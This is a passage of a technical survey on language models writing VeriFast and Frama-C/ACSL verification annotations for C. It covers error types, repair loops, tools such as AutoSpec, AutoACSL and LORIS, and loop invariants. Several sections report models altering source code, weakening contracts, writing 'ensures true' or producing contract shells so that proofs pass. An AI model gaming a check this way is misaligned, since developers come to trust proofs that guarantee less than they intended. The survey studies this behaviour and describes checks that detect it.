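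Missing lemma calls stop proofs in a similar way. For example, the invariant of a loop over a linked list may require a single segment from the head to the current node. After an iteration, VeriFast has two adjoining segments, and the annotator must call a lemma to join them. Of the 331 errors involving lemmas, 62% were missing calls.

Simple commands, mainly `open` and `close`, were the part that needed repair in 767 errors, or 46%. The command was missing in 58% of these cases and redundant in 31%. A redundant `open` can also stop a proof, because VeriFast can only open a predicate it already has. Contracts and predicate definitions account for another 381 errors.

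Only 61 errors involved loop invariants, but 25 of those (41%) were theoretical, compared with 6% of errors of all kinds. The array example in the table shows why. Its invariant is that the array has ten elements with some values, which is true throughout the loop but does not imply that the elements are all zero at the end. The invariant `done` in `clamp_all` is meant to prevent the same problem.

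Fan and colleagues conclude that 94% of the errors come from limited knowledge of the verifier rather than from faulty logic. However, this is a percentage of errors rather than of failed outputs, and one theoretical error is enough to make a draft unprovable. If each of the 102 theoretical errors occurred in a different output, they would affect 29% of the failed outputs. The sample also overrepresents hard functions. The models failed on 79% of attempts at the sampled functions, compared with 69% across the whole dataset, so the mix of errors may differ for easier code.

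The mix of error types also depends on the input and the model. Natural-language input led to 62% of the compile errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about as many compile errors as the other two models but only 9 theoretical errors, compared with 37 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 56 for GPT-4o.

### Changes to the code or the contract

Developers can see when a proof fails, but a successful proof can mislead them. If a model changes the code and the verifier accepts the result, the proof applies to the changed program rather than the original. A weakened contract can be just as misleading, because the verifier proves less than the developer intended.

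Fan and colleagues compared every output with its input and found changed source code in 246 of the 2,727 outputs (9.0%). In 143 of these, the edits stopped the code from compiling, for example because the model included a header file that does not exist or repeated whole blocks of code. VeriFast rejects such outputs, so they do little harm. Another 102 changed the program's meaning slightly, for example by adding or deleting an `if` statement, using a different variable, or inventing a body for a library function. These changes are dangerous because the altered code can pass verification.

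The models weakened the contract in 116 outputs and altered it in some other way in 90 (7.6% in total). All but two of the weakened contracts came from natural-language input, where the model had no formal contract to copy. These numbers are less certain than those for source code, because an English comment often has more than one reasonable translation. Agreement between the reviewers' independent judgments was 0.38 for contracts and 0.73 for code, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

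In another 146 outputs, the model strengthened the contract, which Fan and colleagues count as preserving behavior. That is reasonable for a stronger postcondition, but a stronger precondition can make the proof easier by excluding inputs the function was supposed to handle.

The 31.4% success rate counts every output that VeriFast accepted, even if the model had changed the original code or contract. Excluding the 143 outputs that did not compile, at most 309 outputs had changed code or a weakened or altered contract, according to the published counts. If VeriFast accepted all 309, the other 546 accepted outputs, or 20% of all outputs, kept the original code and contract. The share of outputs that both verified and kept them is therefore between 20% and 31.4%.

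Models make similar changes when they work with other verifiers. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model was supposed to add only annotations, but it also changed a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) lists ways of cheating, including replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`, which any code satisfies.

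To prevent changes to the code, Banerjee and colleagues remove the annotations from the model's output and reject the output if the remaining program differs from the original. This check is easy to apply to C because ACSL and VeriFast annotations are comments. A script can strip all comments from the two versions and compare what is left. If the developer supplied a contract, the script must compare it separately.

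Some programs cannot be verified as written, so a complete ban on changes would rule out verifying them. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library. VST does not support `goto` or the unusual control flow in the main decoding function, so they first rewrote those parts of the source. They note that their proofs apply to the original library only if the two versions are equivalent. A developer can also rewrite code to make it verifiable, but this should be a deliberate step with its own review, not a side effect of annotation.

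### What carries over to Frama-C

The largest group of VeriFast errors is mostly absent in Frama-C/WP. ACSL has no `open` or `close` commands, because WP gives the solver a predicate's definition and the solver can apply it without annotations marking where. Memory access can still cause failures, but the usual fix is to add a clause such as `\valid` to the precondition.

Compile errors carry over. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini-3 only the code, 10% of the programs ended up with syntax errors in their annotations. Models must get details such as the order of clauses right because, according to *AutoICE* (2025), Frama-C checks them. Theoretical errors carry over too, since an invariant that omits a necessary fact is too weak in any verifier. Facts that require induction still need lemmas, as with the recursive definition in the contest problem about diamond-shaped figures.

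Timeouts matter more in Frama-C than in VeriFast because Frama-C's WP plugin leaves more of the proof search to its solvers. A timeout does not show whether the goal is false or just hard to prove.

Changing the solver may remove a timeout without producing a proof. For GPT-5.2's annotations on the CASP files, Beg and colleagues recorded 272 timeouts with Alt-Ergo but only 8 to 20 with each of the three other solvers. The mean discharge rate barely changed, so the other solvers probably stopped without proving most of these goals.

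It also helps to know which formula timed out. *Quokka* (2025) separates timeouts while proving an invariant from timeouts while using it to prove the target assertion. In some of its examples, the invariant was correct but trivial, or only restated the assertion. More time may not help in such cases, because the model has not broken the problem into easier steps.

### How the errors change with newer models

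The three models in the VeriFast study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer syntax errors, at least in familiar notations. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), a paper on Dafny, such errors fell from 27% of attempts with GPT-4 to 1% with Claude Opus 4.5.

Less familiar notations still cause errors. Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write contracts for C++ functions in a few logical notations, including separation logic. After translation into runtime checks, the contracts failed to compile for 14% of the functions in one code collection and 31% in another. VeriFast's notation is also rare, so compile errors may fall more slowly in VeriFast than in Dafny.

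Missing proof steps are likely to become less of an obstacle. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 prove lemmas from Iris, a separation-logic library for Rocq. The model proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, with error messages from the proof checker and up to thirty tries per lemma. Iris is public, so the model may have seen some of the existing proofs. Experts had also written the lemma statements, whereas a model that annotates C code must often find the invariants itself.

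Finding strong enough invariants remains difficult. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests models as recent as OpenAI's Astra and Sol on proofs about system designs in the specification language TLA+. Of 2,068 failures, only 31 were syntax or semantic errors, while 1,455 were incomplete proofs. In many of the incomplete proofs, the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had proved helper lemmas without connecting them to the goal. In another 537 failures, the agent gave the whole goal to the automatic provers without dividing it into steps.

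### An order for checking a failed draft

These results suggest the following order for diagnosing a draft in either tool.

1. Compare the code and any supplied contract with the originals. Do this for drafts that verify as well, because the verifier cannot detect the substitution.
2. Fix syntax and type errors. They hide everything else, and the verifier's messages usually show where they are.
3. At the point where the proof stops, write down what the annotations guarantee there and check by hand whether the required fact follows. If the function has a loop, start with its invariant.
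4. If the fact follows, help the tool. In VeriFast, switch on the option that inserts simple `open` and `close` commands, which would have fixed 39.4% of the errors with those commands, then look for a missing lemma. In Frama-C, try a longer time limit or another solver, then add an intermediate assertion to split the goal.
5. If the fact does not follow but is true of the code, strengthen the invariant or the contract. A person should approve any change to the contract.
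6. If the fact is false for some permitted input, the precondition may be too broad or the code may have a bug. Decide which before changing either.

The order starts with the checks that take the least effort. It also separates a missing proof step from a missing fact, because more work on the proof can't fix an invariant that is too weak.

The liblzma project shows steps 3 and 5 in practice. Shlyakhtun and colleagues let their agents write proofs but not change contracts or definitions. One agent reached a goal that held only if the decoder was never in a certain combination of states, but the loop invariant allowed that combination. The agent stopped and reported why the proof was impossible, why the C code could never reach those states, and which additional clause would exclude them. A person checked the argument and approved the clause. The agents then had to prove the stronger invariant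 at nine places in the function.

In the same project, agents sometimes blamed a timeout on the tools and tried to work around it, when the real cause was an overly broad proof command. They also sometimes mistook a slow but correct step for a logic error. In both cases, a more targeted command usually solved the problem.

Step 6 also applied when the team verified the decoder. They found that a call with no input could make the code add zero to a null pointer and subtract one null pointer from another, both of which the C standard leaves undefined. They excluded this call in the precondition of the main decoding function. The proof therefore holds for all other calls, but the defect remains in the code, and readers can now see it in the contract.

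## Repairing a draft with verifier feedback and program analysis

Most recent tools for writing ACSL run the verifier on the model's first draft, return the verifier's messages to the model and ask for a corrected version. Some also analyze the program beforehand and add the results to the prompt, so that the first draft is closer to one the verifier can prove. Both methods raise full-proof rates well above those of single attempts, but they can also produce fully proved contracts that guarantee very little.

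### How the loop works

A typical tool follows these steps:

1. It builds a prompt from the C code, instructions about ACSL and often a few annotated examples.
2. The model writes annotations, and the tool inserts them into the code.
3. Frama-C parses the result. If it finds a syntax or type error, the tool returns the message to the model.
4. Once the annotations parse, WP generates goals and the solvers try to prove them. The tool returns the unproved goals along with the current annotations.
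5. The model revises its draft and the tool checks it again, until WP proves every goal or the tool reaches a limit.

A simple loop in *AutoICE* returns Frama-C's errors first and WP's errors afterwards, in both cases with the written requirement and the annotated code.

An unproved goal can have several causes, so some tools add a diagnosis. VeriGen-C, the full system that Wang and Sun built around GPT-5.4, first shortens the verifier's output to the relevant messages. The model then diagnoses the failure, and fixed rules determine the repair. VeriGen-C has a budget of five repairs to the annotations alone, followed by up to three that may also change the C code. It can change the code only after two annotation repairs have failed and the model has attributed the failure to the code's structure, such as a loop with many `break` statements. Changing the code is acceptable because VeriGen-C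 wrote it.

The next table shows how much repair added. The number of successful first drafts is the total minus the successes that needed repair.

| Task set | Tasks | Every goal proved in the first draft | Every goal proved by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 42 | 95 |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 48 | 61 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 53 | 142 |

Even the first drafts did better than GPT-5.4's single answers to the same tasks, of which WP fully proved 13, 31 and 21. VeriGen-C writes the code, loop annotations and contract in separate calls, and it prompts the model for code that is easy to verify.

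### AutoSpec and the cost of deleting too early

*Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoSpec, the most common baseline for later ACSL systems. AutoSpec deletes failed annotations instead of asking the model to correct them.

AutoSpec starts with a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which, and adds each loop as its own node. For a bubble sort, the chain runs from `main` to the sorting function, its outer loop, its inner loop and finally `swap`. Working from the bottom up, AutoSpec puts a placeholder in the code at each node and asks the model to fill it in, showing it only the relevant code and the annotations already written for whatever that code calls. It deletes any annotation that Frama-C rejects or cannot prove. If the target assertion is still unproved, AutoSpec keeps the surviving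 annotations and asks for more, for up to five rounds.

In one example, a function adds three integers through pointers. The first round produced a precondition that the pointers are valid and a postcondition that the result is the sum. WP could not prove the target assertion in the caller, because the contract still allowed the function to change the three values. The second round added `assigns \nothing`, and the proof succeeded.

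With GPT-3.5-turbo, AutoSpec verified 199 of 251 programs (79%), but 200 of these programs needed only loop invariants. Of the 51 that also needed contracts, it verified 31 (61%), counting a program as solved if any of five runs succeeded. Wen and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributed on these 51 programs. When the model annotated whole programs at once, it solved 5 without examples and 9 with three examples. Most of the improvement came from dividing the program into nodes, which raised the number solved to 26. Checking the annotations along the way raised it to 27, and allowing five rounds raised it to 31.

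Deletion can also remove correct annotations. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a function in which a loop counts `x` down from `c` to zero while `y` counts up, and which then returns `y`. The invariant `0 <= x` is correct if `c` is not negative. But AutoSpec checks loops before it writes the function's contract, so the precondition `c >= 0` does not exist yet and WP cannot prove the invariant. AutoSpec then deletes the invariant, and adding the precondition later does not restore it. Without the invariant, WP can establish only that `x <= 0` after the loop, not that `x` is zero, so it cannot prove that the function returns `c`.

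Frama-C's error messages can also lead AutoSpec to keep a wrong annotation. A loop may have only one `loop variant`. When the model wrote three for one loop, Frama-C reported the earliest remaining one as an error each time, so AutoSpec deleted the first two and kept the third, which was wrong.

Chen and colleagues' own tool, SLD-Spec, runs the verifier only after a whole function has annotations. Before that, the model filters the candidate annotations by restating each one in English and judging whether the code satisfies it. SLD-Spec also splits functions into slices, each containing only the statements that affect a particular variable.

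| Tool | Handling of failed annotations | Verified, of 51 simple programs | Verified, of 11 with complex control flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | Deletes them at once | 27 | 0 |
| SpecGen | Returns errors to the model, then tries mutations | 36 | 2 |
| SLD-Spec | Delays the check until the function is complete | 37 | 10 |

Slicing alone verified none of the 11 harder programs, model-based filtering alone verified 8, and the two together verified 10. The evidence for delaying the check is strong on these programs, but they are a narrow test because Chen and colleagues built them by combining and rearranging programs from the simple set.

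### AutoACSL's program analysis

AutoACSL, by Zhou and colleagues, combines verifier feedback with a more detailed analysis of the code. It first converts each program into a code property graph, which records the program's syntax, the order in which statements can run, which values depend on which others, and which statements depend on which conditions. It then extracts facts from the graph and turns them into specific requests in the prompt.

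| Fact from the graph | Annotations the prompt requests |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic that uses the function's inputs | Preconditions that rule out overflow and division by zero |
| Each path through the function and the value it returns | One conditional postcondition per path |
| Each loop's condition, the variables it changes and how | Loop invariants, `loop assigns` and a `loop variant` |
| Memory that the function reads or writes, and pointers that may overlap | Preconditions on valid and separate memory, and `assigns` |
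| Arguments that shrink in recursive calls | A `decreases` clause, which shows that the recursion ends |

The prompt leaves out requests that do not apply, such as those about loops in a function without any.

After each check, AutoACSL counts how many goals WP proved, how many failed, how many had an unknown result and how many timed out. To judge progress, it looks first for a drop in failed goals, then for more proved goals or fewer unknown results and timeouts. It stops when WP proves every goal, when a round brings no progress, or when syntax errors persist for a set number of rounds. If it never reaches a full proof, it keeps the candidate with the highest share of proved goals. If no candidate has a proof ratio, it keeps one without syntax errors where possible.

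Choosing the candidate contract with the highest share of proved goals favors short contracts. A candidate with 9 of 10 goals proved beats one with 24 of 30, even if the longer one establishes much more about the function.

### The array_average example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a function that averages an array:

```c
int array_average(int a[], int size) {
  int i;
  int sum = 0;
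  for (i = 0; i < size; ++i) {
    sum += a[i];
  }
  return sum / size;
}
```

Apart from invalid memory access, the possible errors are overflow in `sum += a[i]` and division by zero in `sum / size` when the array is empty. When Zhou and colleagues asked a model only for a complete contract, it wrote `size > 0` but nothing about overflow, and WP left the overflow goal unproved. When the prompt listed the arithmetic operations, the model added a bound on the elements.

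These preconditions would rule out both errors, with `INT_MAX` as the largest value of an `int`:

```c
/*@ requires nonempty: size > 0;
    requires mem: \valid_read(a + (0 .. size-1));
    requires small: \forall integer k; 0 <= k < size ==>
      -(INT_MAX / size) <= a[k] <= INT_MAX / size;
*/
```

Let B be `INT_MAX / size`, rounded down. After `i` iterations, `sum` lies between -i × B and i × B. Since `i` never exceeds `size`, `sum` never exceeds size × B, which is at most `INT_MAX`. WP needs this range as a loop invariant.

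The invariant multiplies `i` by a value that depends on `size`, and products of variables are often hard for solvers. A model could avoid this by requiring at most 1,000 elements, each between -1,000,000 and 1,000,000. That would make the proof easier, but the function would accept fewer inputs.

The analysis can also give bad hints. The sample prompt suggests `0 <= i < size` as a bound for the loop counter, but `i` equals `size` after the last iteration, so the correct invariant is `0 <= i <= size`. Verifier feedback can catch this kind of mistake, because WP would fail to prove that the loop preserves the suggested bound.

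Because of the preconditions, the verifier must now prove at each call that the array is not empty and that every element is within the bound. For 1,000 elements and a 32-bit `int`, the bound is 2,147,483. A caller that reads the values from a file must check them first or adopt a similar precondition, which its own callers must then satisfy.

The bound also excludes harmless inputs. For the array {2000000000, -2000000000}, the running sum is 2,000,000,000 and then 0, so nothing overflows. But the bound for two elements is 1,073,741,823, so a verified caller cannot pass this array. The exact condition is that every running sum fits in an `int`, which is harder for callers to prove. Declaring `sum` as a 64-bit integer would remove the need for any bound. AutoACSL only writes annotations, so a person has to notice that changing the code would be better than restricting the callers.

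These preconditions also don't specify what the function returns. A postcondition about the average needs a formal definition of an array's sum, and models often get this wrong. In *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and AutoSpec a similar checksum loop from aerospace software. All three wrote incorrect invariants that used sum functions Frama-C does not define and assumed `0 <= i <= len`, which is false when `len` is negative and the loop never runs.

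SESpec, a tool by Yang and colleagues, gives the model a template to fill in. Like VeriFast, it steps through the code with symbols instead of values, which yields an exact description of any part without loops. For each loop, it writes an invariant with gaps, such as "if `len` was positive at the start, then" followed by a placeholder for the checksum. The model only has to fill the gaps, so it cannot easily omit the case in which the loop is skipped.

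### AutoACSL's results

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoACSL on 604 programs from four datasets, one of which they filtered to remove programs with undefined calls. Gemini 3 gave the best results. The last column of the table is the product of the two published rates.

| Dataset | Programs | Annotations parse | Every goal proved, among those that parse | Every goal proved, of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
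| Programs from GitHub | 41 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Benchmark also used for AutoSpec | 57 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Second public benchmark | 93 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| CASP | 413 | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| All | 604 | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Although the paper describes the denominator of the full-proof rate in two ways, the results for Grok-4.1 settle the question. Its annotations parsed for 74% of the programs, yet its full-proof rate was 91%. That is possible only if the second figure leaves out annotations that did not parse. Over all programs, Grok-4.1's rate is about 67%, and the rate for GPT-5.2 and o4-mini is 81% each. (Grok-4.1's figure is uncertain, because its parse rates for the four datasets average 82%, not 74%.)

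The reported gains over code-only prompting, from 24.7% to 51.7% across the four models, are relative increases and not percentage points. Gemini 3's parse rate rose from 90% to 98%, and Zhou and colleagues report this as 8.9%. By the same arithmetic, the smallest and largest gains in full-proof rate are these:

| Model | Reported gain | Code only | AutoACSL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
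| Gemini 3 | 24.7% | 77% | 96% | 19 |
| Grok-4.1 | 51.7% | 60% | 91% | 31 |

The gains are larger if annotations that did not parse count as failures. Gemini 3's success rate rises from about 69% to 94% of all programs, and Grok-4.1's from 27% to 67%. Zhou and colleagues do not state whether the code-only version could also repair its drafts. If it could not, the gains reflect the feedback loop as well as the program analysis.

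AutoACSL also beat AutoSpec when both used GPT-3.5-turbo, verifying 45 of 57 programs to AutoSpec's 37. The paper calls this a 14% improvement, which here means 14 percentage points. AutoSpec's total includes programs that it solved in only some of its five runs, and Zhou and colleagues do not say how many times they ran AutoACSL.

The 96% rate mostly reflects simple code, since CASP's short, isolated functions make up 68% of the programs. Gemini 3's full-proof rate was 99% for programs with no arrays or pointers and at most one loop, but 77% for programs that combine loops with pointers or several arrays, up from 44% with code-only prompting.

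### What the loop rewards

A loop that stops at a full proof can accept a contract that is easier to prove but no better. For `array_average`, a model could write `requires size == 1`. The sum of one element cannot overflow and the divisor is not zero, so WP can prove that both operations are safe, but the contract no longer covers arrays with more than one element. AutoACSL's stopping rule would also count deleting a failed postcondition as progress, because fewer goals fail.

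Zhou and colleagues report the average number of goals, 16 for Gemini 3 and 12 for Grok-4.1, as a sign of how detailed the contracts are. This gives some reassurance, but loop annotations and runtime checks also produce goals, so a contract can have many goals and still guarantee nothing about the result.

To measure the problem, Wang and Sun ran a version of VeriGen-C without diagnosis, which rewrote the code and annotations together after every failure. They then counted "shell-only" contracts, which cover properties such as memory safety or the range of the result but not what the function is meant to do.

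| Task set | With diagnosis: proved | Of these, shell-only | Without diagnosis: proved | Of these, shell-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 95 | 9 | 80 | 36 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 142 | 8 | 128 | 58 |
| FM-Bench | 61 | 0 | 58 | 46 |

Without diagnosis, almost as many programs were fully proved, but far more of the contracts were empty. On FM-Bench, only 9 of the 58 proved contracts matched the requirement.

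The FM-Bench result is too extreme for repair alone to explain. Both versions were supposed to create their first drafts in the same way, and 48 of VeriGen-C's 70 first drafts on FM-Bench needed no repair. That would leave about 22 tasks for the repair loop, too few to produce 46 empty contracts. The first drafts must have differed for a reason Wang and Sun do not give. On the other two task sets, enough drafts needed repair for the loop to account for the difference, so those results are better evidence of the loop's effect.

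A stronger model does not remove the problem. On HumanEval-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a full proof on 124 tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so on 95. But 47 of Gemini's contracts were shell-only, and the two models had almost the same number of contracts that matched the requirement, with 77 for Gemini and 73 for GPT-5.4.

A fixed target assertion rules out some contracts that are too weak or too restrictive. In AutoSpec's bubble sort example, `main` sorts 5,000 elements and then asserts that they are in order, which rules out an empty postcondition and a precondition that allows only one element. But this checks only that the contract is sufficient for this one caller.

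Other tools try to judge the contract itself. *NL2ACSL* (Su, Wu and Zhao, 2026) translates written descriptions into contracts and uses reinforcement learning to train an evaluator, which picks the candidate closest to the intended meaning. Its reported verification success rates are 74.4% with GPT-4o and 69.5% with DeepSeek-V3. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent that looks for contracts that are too weak after verification and sends them back for strengthening.

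SpecAgent also addresses the problem of repairing the wrong contract. When a callee's postcondition is too weak for the caller's proof, a tool that repairs only the failed annotation keeps rewriting the caller's contract without success. SpecAgent can trace the failure to the callee and strengthen its contract, even if that contract had already passed verification. It is allowed to edit only annotations, not the code.

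SpecAgent proved 604 of 811 verification targets (74%) from two benchmarks, compared with 523 (64%) for the best existing tool. Ma and colleagues also measured the quality of the contracts in a separate test on 50 programs from 14 real repositories. With DeepSeek-V4, SpecAgent reached 97% precision and 89% recall in producing correct and sufficiently strong annotations, outperforming the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6.

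### Rounds, time and tokens

Repair loops are usually short. AutoSpec needed only one round for most of the programs it solved. VeriGen-C averaged 2.1 to 4.1 iterations per task, depending on the task set, and 6 to 10 model calls. On HumanEval-X, it used about 51,000 tokens per task with GPT-5.4. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used 91,000 and produced fewer contracts that matched the requirement. Zhou and colleagues do not report AutoACSL's costs or number of rounds.

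Running the verifier can take longer than running the model. AutoSpec averaged 89 seconds on the programs with contracts, but its model queries averaged less than 10 seconds. Chen and colleagues measured 100 seconds per program for AutoSpec and 28 for SLD-Spec, which checks less often.

VeriGen-C and SLD-Spec both allow a solver eight seconds per goal. SLD-Spec failed to verify only one complex program. Its candidate annotations included a correct set, but some of the proofs took several hundred seconds. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 300 seconds for one set of candidates and removed the incorrect annotations by hand, Frama-C verified the program. A limit that long would be impractical inside the loop because the solver would also run for 300 seconds on every false candidate.

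## Loop invariants and frame conditions

AutoACSL succeeded less often on programs that combine loops with pointers or several arrays. Verifying these programs requires loop invariants and frame conditions, which are easy to get slightly wrong.

### The three obligations of an invariant

Suppose that P holds before a loop, the loop runs its body S while B is true, and Q must hold afterwards. An invariant I has to meet three obligations:

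- Entry: P implies I, so I is true before the first iteration.
- Preservation: {I and B} S {I}. If I and B are true, I is still true after the body has run once.
- Exit: I and not B together imply Q, so I is strong enough to prove what must hold after the loop.

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues explain in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) that finding an invariant is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every loop. Checking a proposed invariant is much easier, and an SMT solver can do it efficiently for simple integer loops. The task therefore suits language models, because the verifier rejects their wrong guesses.

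The loop in `clamp_all`, which lowers every array element above `hi` to `hi`, shows how a candidate can fail. Each of these invariants is true in every run, and each could accompany `bounds`, the invariant that `0 <= i <= n`:

```c
loop invariant at_end: i == n ==> (\forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= hi);
loop invariant last:   i > 0 ==> a[i-1] <= hi;
loop invariant done:   \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= hi;
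```

| Invariant | Entry | Preservation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `at_end` | holds | fails | holds |
| `last` | holds | holds | fails |
| `done` | holds | holds | holds |

`at_end` restates the postcondition for when the loop finishes. Consider a state with `i = 2`, `n = 3`, `hi = 6` and `a = {9, 5, 2}`. No run reaches it, because the loop would already have lowered the 9, but `at_end` allows it because `i` is not yet 3. One more iteration sets `i` to 3 and leaves `a[0]` at 9, which violates `at_end`. Preservation must hold from every state that the invariants allow, so WP cannot prove it.

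The loop invariant `last` covers only the cell that the loop has just visited. WP proves that it holds on entry and that each iteration preserves it, but after the loop it implies only `a[n-1] <= hi`, which is too weak to prove the postcondition `capped`.

`done` covers every visited cell and meets all three obligations. If an annotator adds `done` next to `at_end`, WP can prove `at_end` too, because it assumes all the invariants at the start of an iteration. A tool that checks each candidate invariant separately can therefore reject one that is provable alongside others.

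### Results on integer loops

Kamath and colleagues collected 1,166 C programs from earlier benchmarks and removed those with arrays or pointers. They kept 469 that had one function, one loop and a true assertion to prove. GPT-4 wrote the invariants, and Frama-C checked them.

| Method | Solved, of 469 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt: the program and a request for invariants | 237 | 50.5% |
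| Explanation of invariants and hints about common patterns | 293 | 62.5% |
| The same, with invariants pooled across answers | 383 | 81.7% |
| The same, with repair | 398 | 84.9% |
| Ultimate Automizer, a verifier without a language model | 430 | 91.7% |

GPT-4 had 15 answers per program in every row, so even the 50.5% is not a single-attempt rate. The hints gave general advice, such as to bound every variable and state how variables relate.

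Pooling the invariants from all 15 answers helped most. Kamath and colleagues filtered the pool with Houdini, an older algorithm that repeatedly deletes candidates that fail on entry or that an iteration does not preserve. If one answer contains `bounds` and another contains `done`, the pool can prove goals that neither answer could. Deletion is less risky here than in AutoSpec because these programs have only one function and their starting values are already in the code. AutoSpec could delete a correct invariant because the function's precondition did not exist yet. With pooling, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 370 programs, almost as many as GPT-4.

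Of the 71 programs that remained unsolved, 44 needed an invariant with an "or" in it. In one of them, `x` and `y` rise together until `x` reaches 50. Then `y` falls while `x` keeps rising, so the invariant has to describe each phase separately.

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Mistral-large on 210 integer loops. The models received logical formulas for the starting state, one iteration and the property to prove, but no C code. With up to 50 answers per loop, GPT-4o solved 40% with a plain request, 49% with instructions and 76% with two solved examples in the prompt. Instructions and examples together reached 78%, but that figure excludes the 53% of prompts that exceeded the model's length limit.

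Copying from the examples may explain much of the 76%. Akhond and colleagues chose the examples from the same dataset by structural similarity. In the matched pair they print, the example has the same starting values and loop body as the problem, and its postcondition implies the problem's postcondition. Any invariant that solves the example therefore also solves the problem.

GPT-4o was also asked for a separate invariant for each obligation. It met the entry obligation on 45% of the loops, the exit obligation on 40% and preservation on 15%. Meeting one obligation in isolation means little, because a model that always answered "true" would have met entry and preservation every time. The rates are therefore only weak evidence that preservation is the hardest. GPT-4o met all three obligations separately on 26 loops, but combined the results into a working invariant on only 15 of them.

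Models were poor at repairing wrong invariants. Akhond and colleagues returned 420 wrong invariants to each model. GPT-4o fixed 6% when the message named the failed obligation and 16% when it also gave variable values that broke the invariant. In one case, the model replaced an invariant that failed for n = -1 with one that failed for n = -2, and after further rounds it returned to its first answer.

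### How LORIS checks a model's reasoning

A counterexample shows that an invariant is wrong but not which mistaken belief led the model to write it. LORIS, the tool that Li, Yan and colleagues present in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, looks for that belief in these steps:

1. The model proposes invariants, and Frama-C checks them. If it proves every goal, LORIS stops.
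2. Otherwise, LORIS picks one failed goal, taking entry goals first, then preservation, then exit. The model writes a proof of that goal in numbered English steps.
3. A separate session of the same model translates each step into implications between C expressions.
4. The solver Z3 checks whether each implication is valid. LORIS also checks that its premise follows from facts already stated. It then treats the conclusion as known even if it was wrong, so that it doesn't blame later steps for an earlier mistake.
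5. LORIS tells the model which step failed and why, and asks for new invariants.

In the paper's main example, `a` starts at 0 and goes up or down by one in each of `m` iterations, while `j` counts from 1 to `m`. The program asserts that `a` ends between `-m` and `m`. The model correctly bounded `a` between `-(j - 1)` and `j - 1` but omitted the invariant `j <= m + 1`. Its proof included the step that `j` equals `m + 1` after the loop, translated as `(j > m) ==> (j == m + 1)`. Z3 rejected this step because `j` could be larger. After LORIS reported the failed step, the model added the missing bound. When told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model had instead used the assertion as an invariant. That fails preservation, since an iteration that starts with `a` equal to `m` can raise it to `m + 1`.

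Li and colleagues compared LORIS with LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, which return counterexamples to the model and use conventional algorithms to assemble invariants from its answers. The main test set has 460 C programs, each with one function and one loop. Another 50 involve non-linear properties, such as products of variables. Each tool had five runs per program, with the same limits on time and tokens. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

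| Tool | Solved at least once, of 460 | Successful runs, of 2,300 | Non-linear programs solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 445 | 93.1% | 45 |
| LaM4Inv | 414 | 84.6% | 25 |
| Clause2Inv | 409 | 84.9% | 42 |

LORIS did best on the non-linear set with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 47 of 50 problems with each. Clause2Inv solved 46 and 43 with those models, so LORIS's lead on this set is small. On the main set with GPT-4.1, LORIS used about four times as many tokens per success as Clause2Inv.

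GPT-4.1's first answer was correct in 55% of the 2,300 runs, and feedback raised the success rate to 93%. Some of this gain could come simply from having more attempts. Five independent first answers solved 305 programs at least once, and the other 140 needed feedback. Li and colleagues did not compare LORIS with a version that retries without checking the reasoning, so it is unclear how much the check itself helps.

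Li and colleagues inspected 108 steps translated into logic and found 90 correct (83%). One kind of error turned the assignment `x = x + 1` into an equation, which no number satisfies. Such errors can give the model misleading feedback but cannot make LORIS accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C does the final check.

Some of the remaining failures resemble those of GPT-4 in 2023. In one program, a flag determines whether `j` equals `2*k + 2` or `k` stays at zero. The model wrote an invariant that one or the other holds, which is true, but the loop does not provably preserve it unless the invariant also states which case goes with which value of the flag. After feedback, the model weakened or deleted the invariant instead of strengthening it. In another program, the model kept trying to repair its reasoning about a branch without detecting that the branch can never run.

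### Why these scores do not carry over to arrays and pointers

The integer benchmarks contain no arrays or pointers, so their invariants are mostly short formulas about a few variables. An array invariant has to describe many cells, often including those the loop has not reached yet.

`clamp_all` needs such an invariant if its contract is to be exact. To exclude a function that writes `hi` into every cell, the annotator could add a postcondition that each cell equals its old value or `hi`, whichever is smaller. The invariant must then state the same for the visited cells, but that is not enough. The clause `loop assigns` allows any cell of the array to have changed, so WP does not know that the next cell still has its old value. The annotator has to add this:

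```c
loop invariant rest: \forall integer k; i <= k < n ==> a[k] == \at(a[k], Pre);
```

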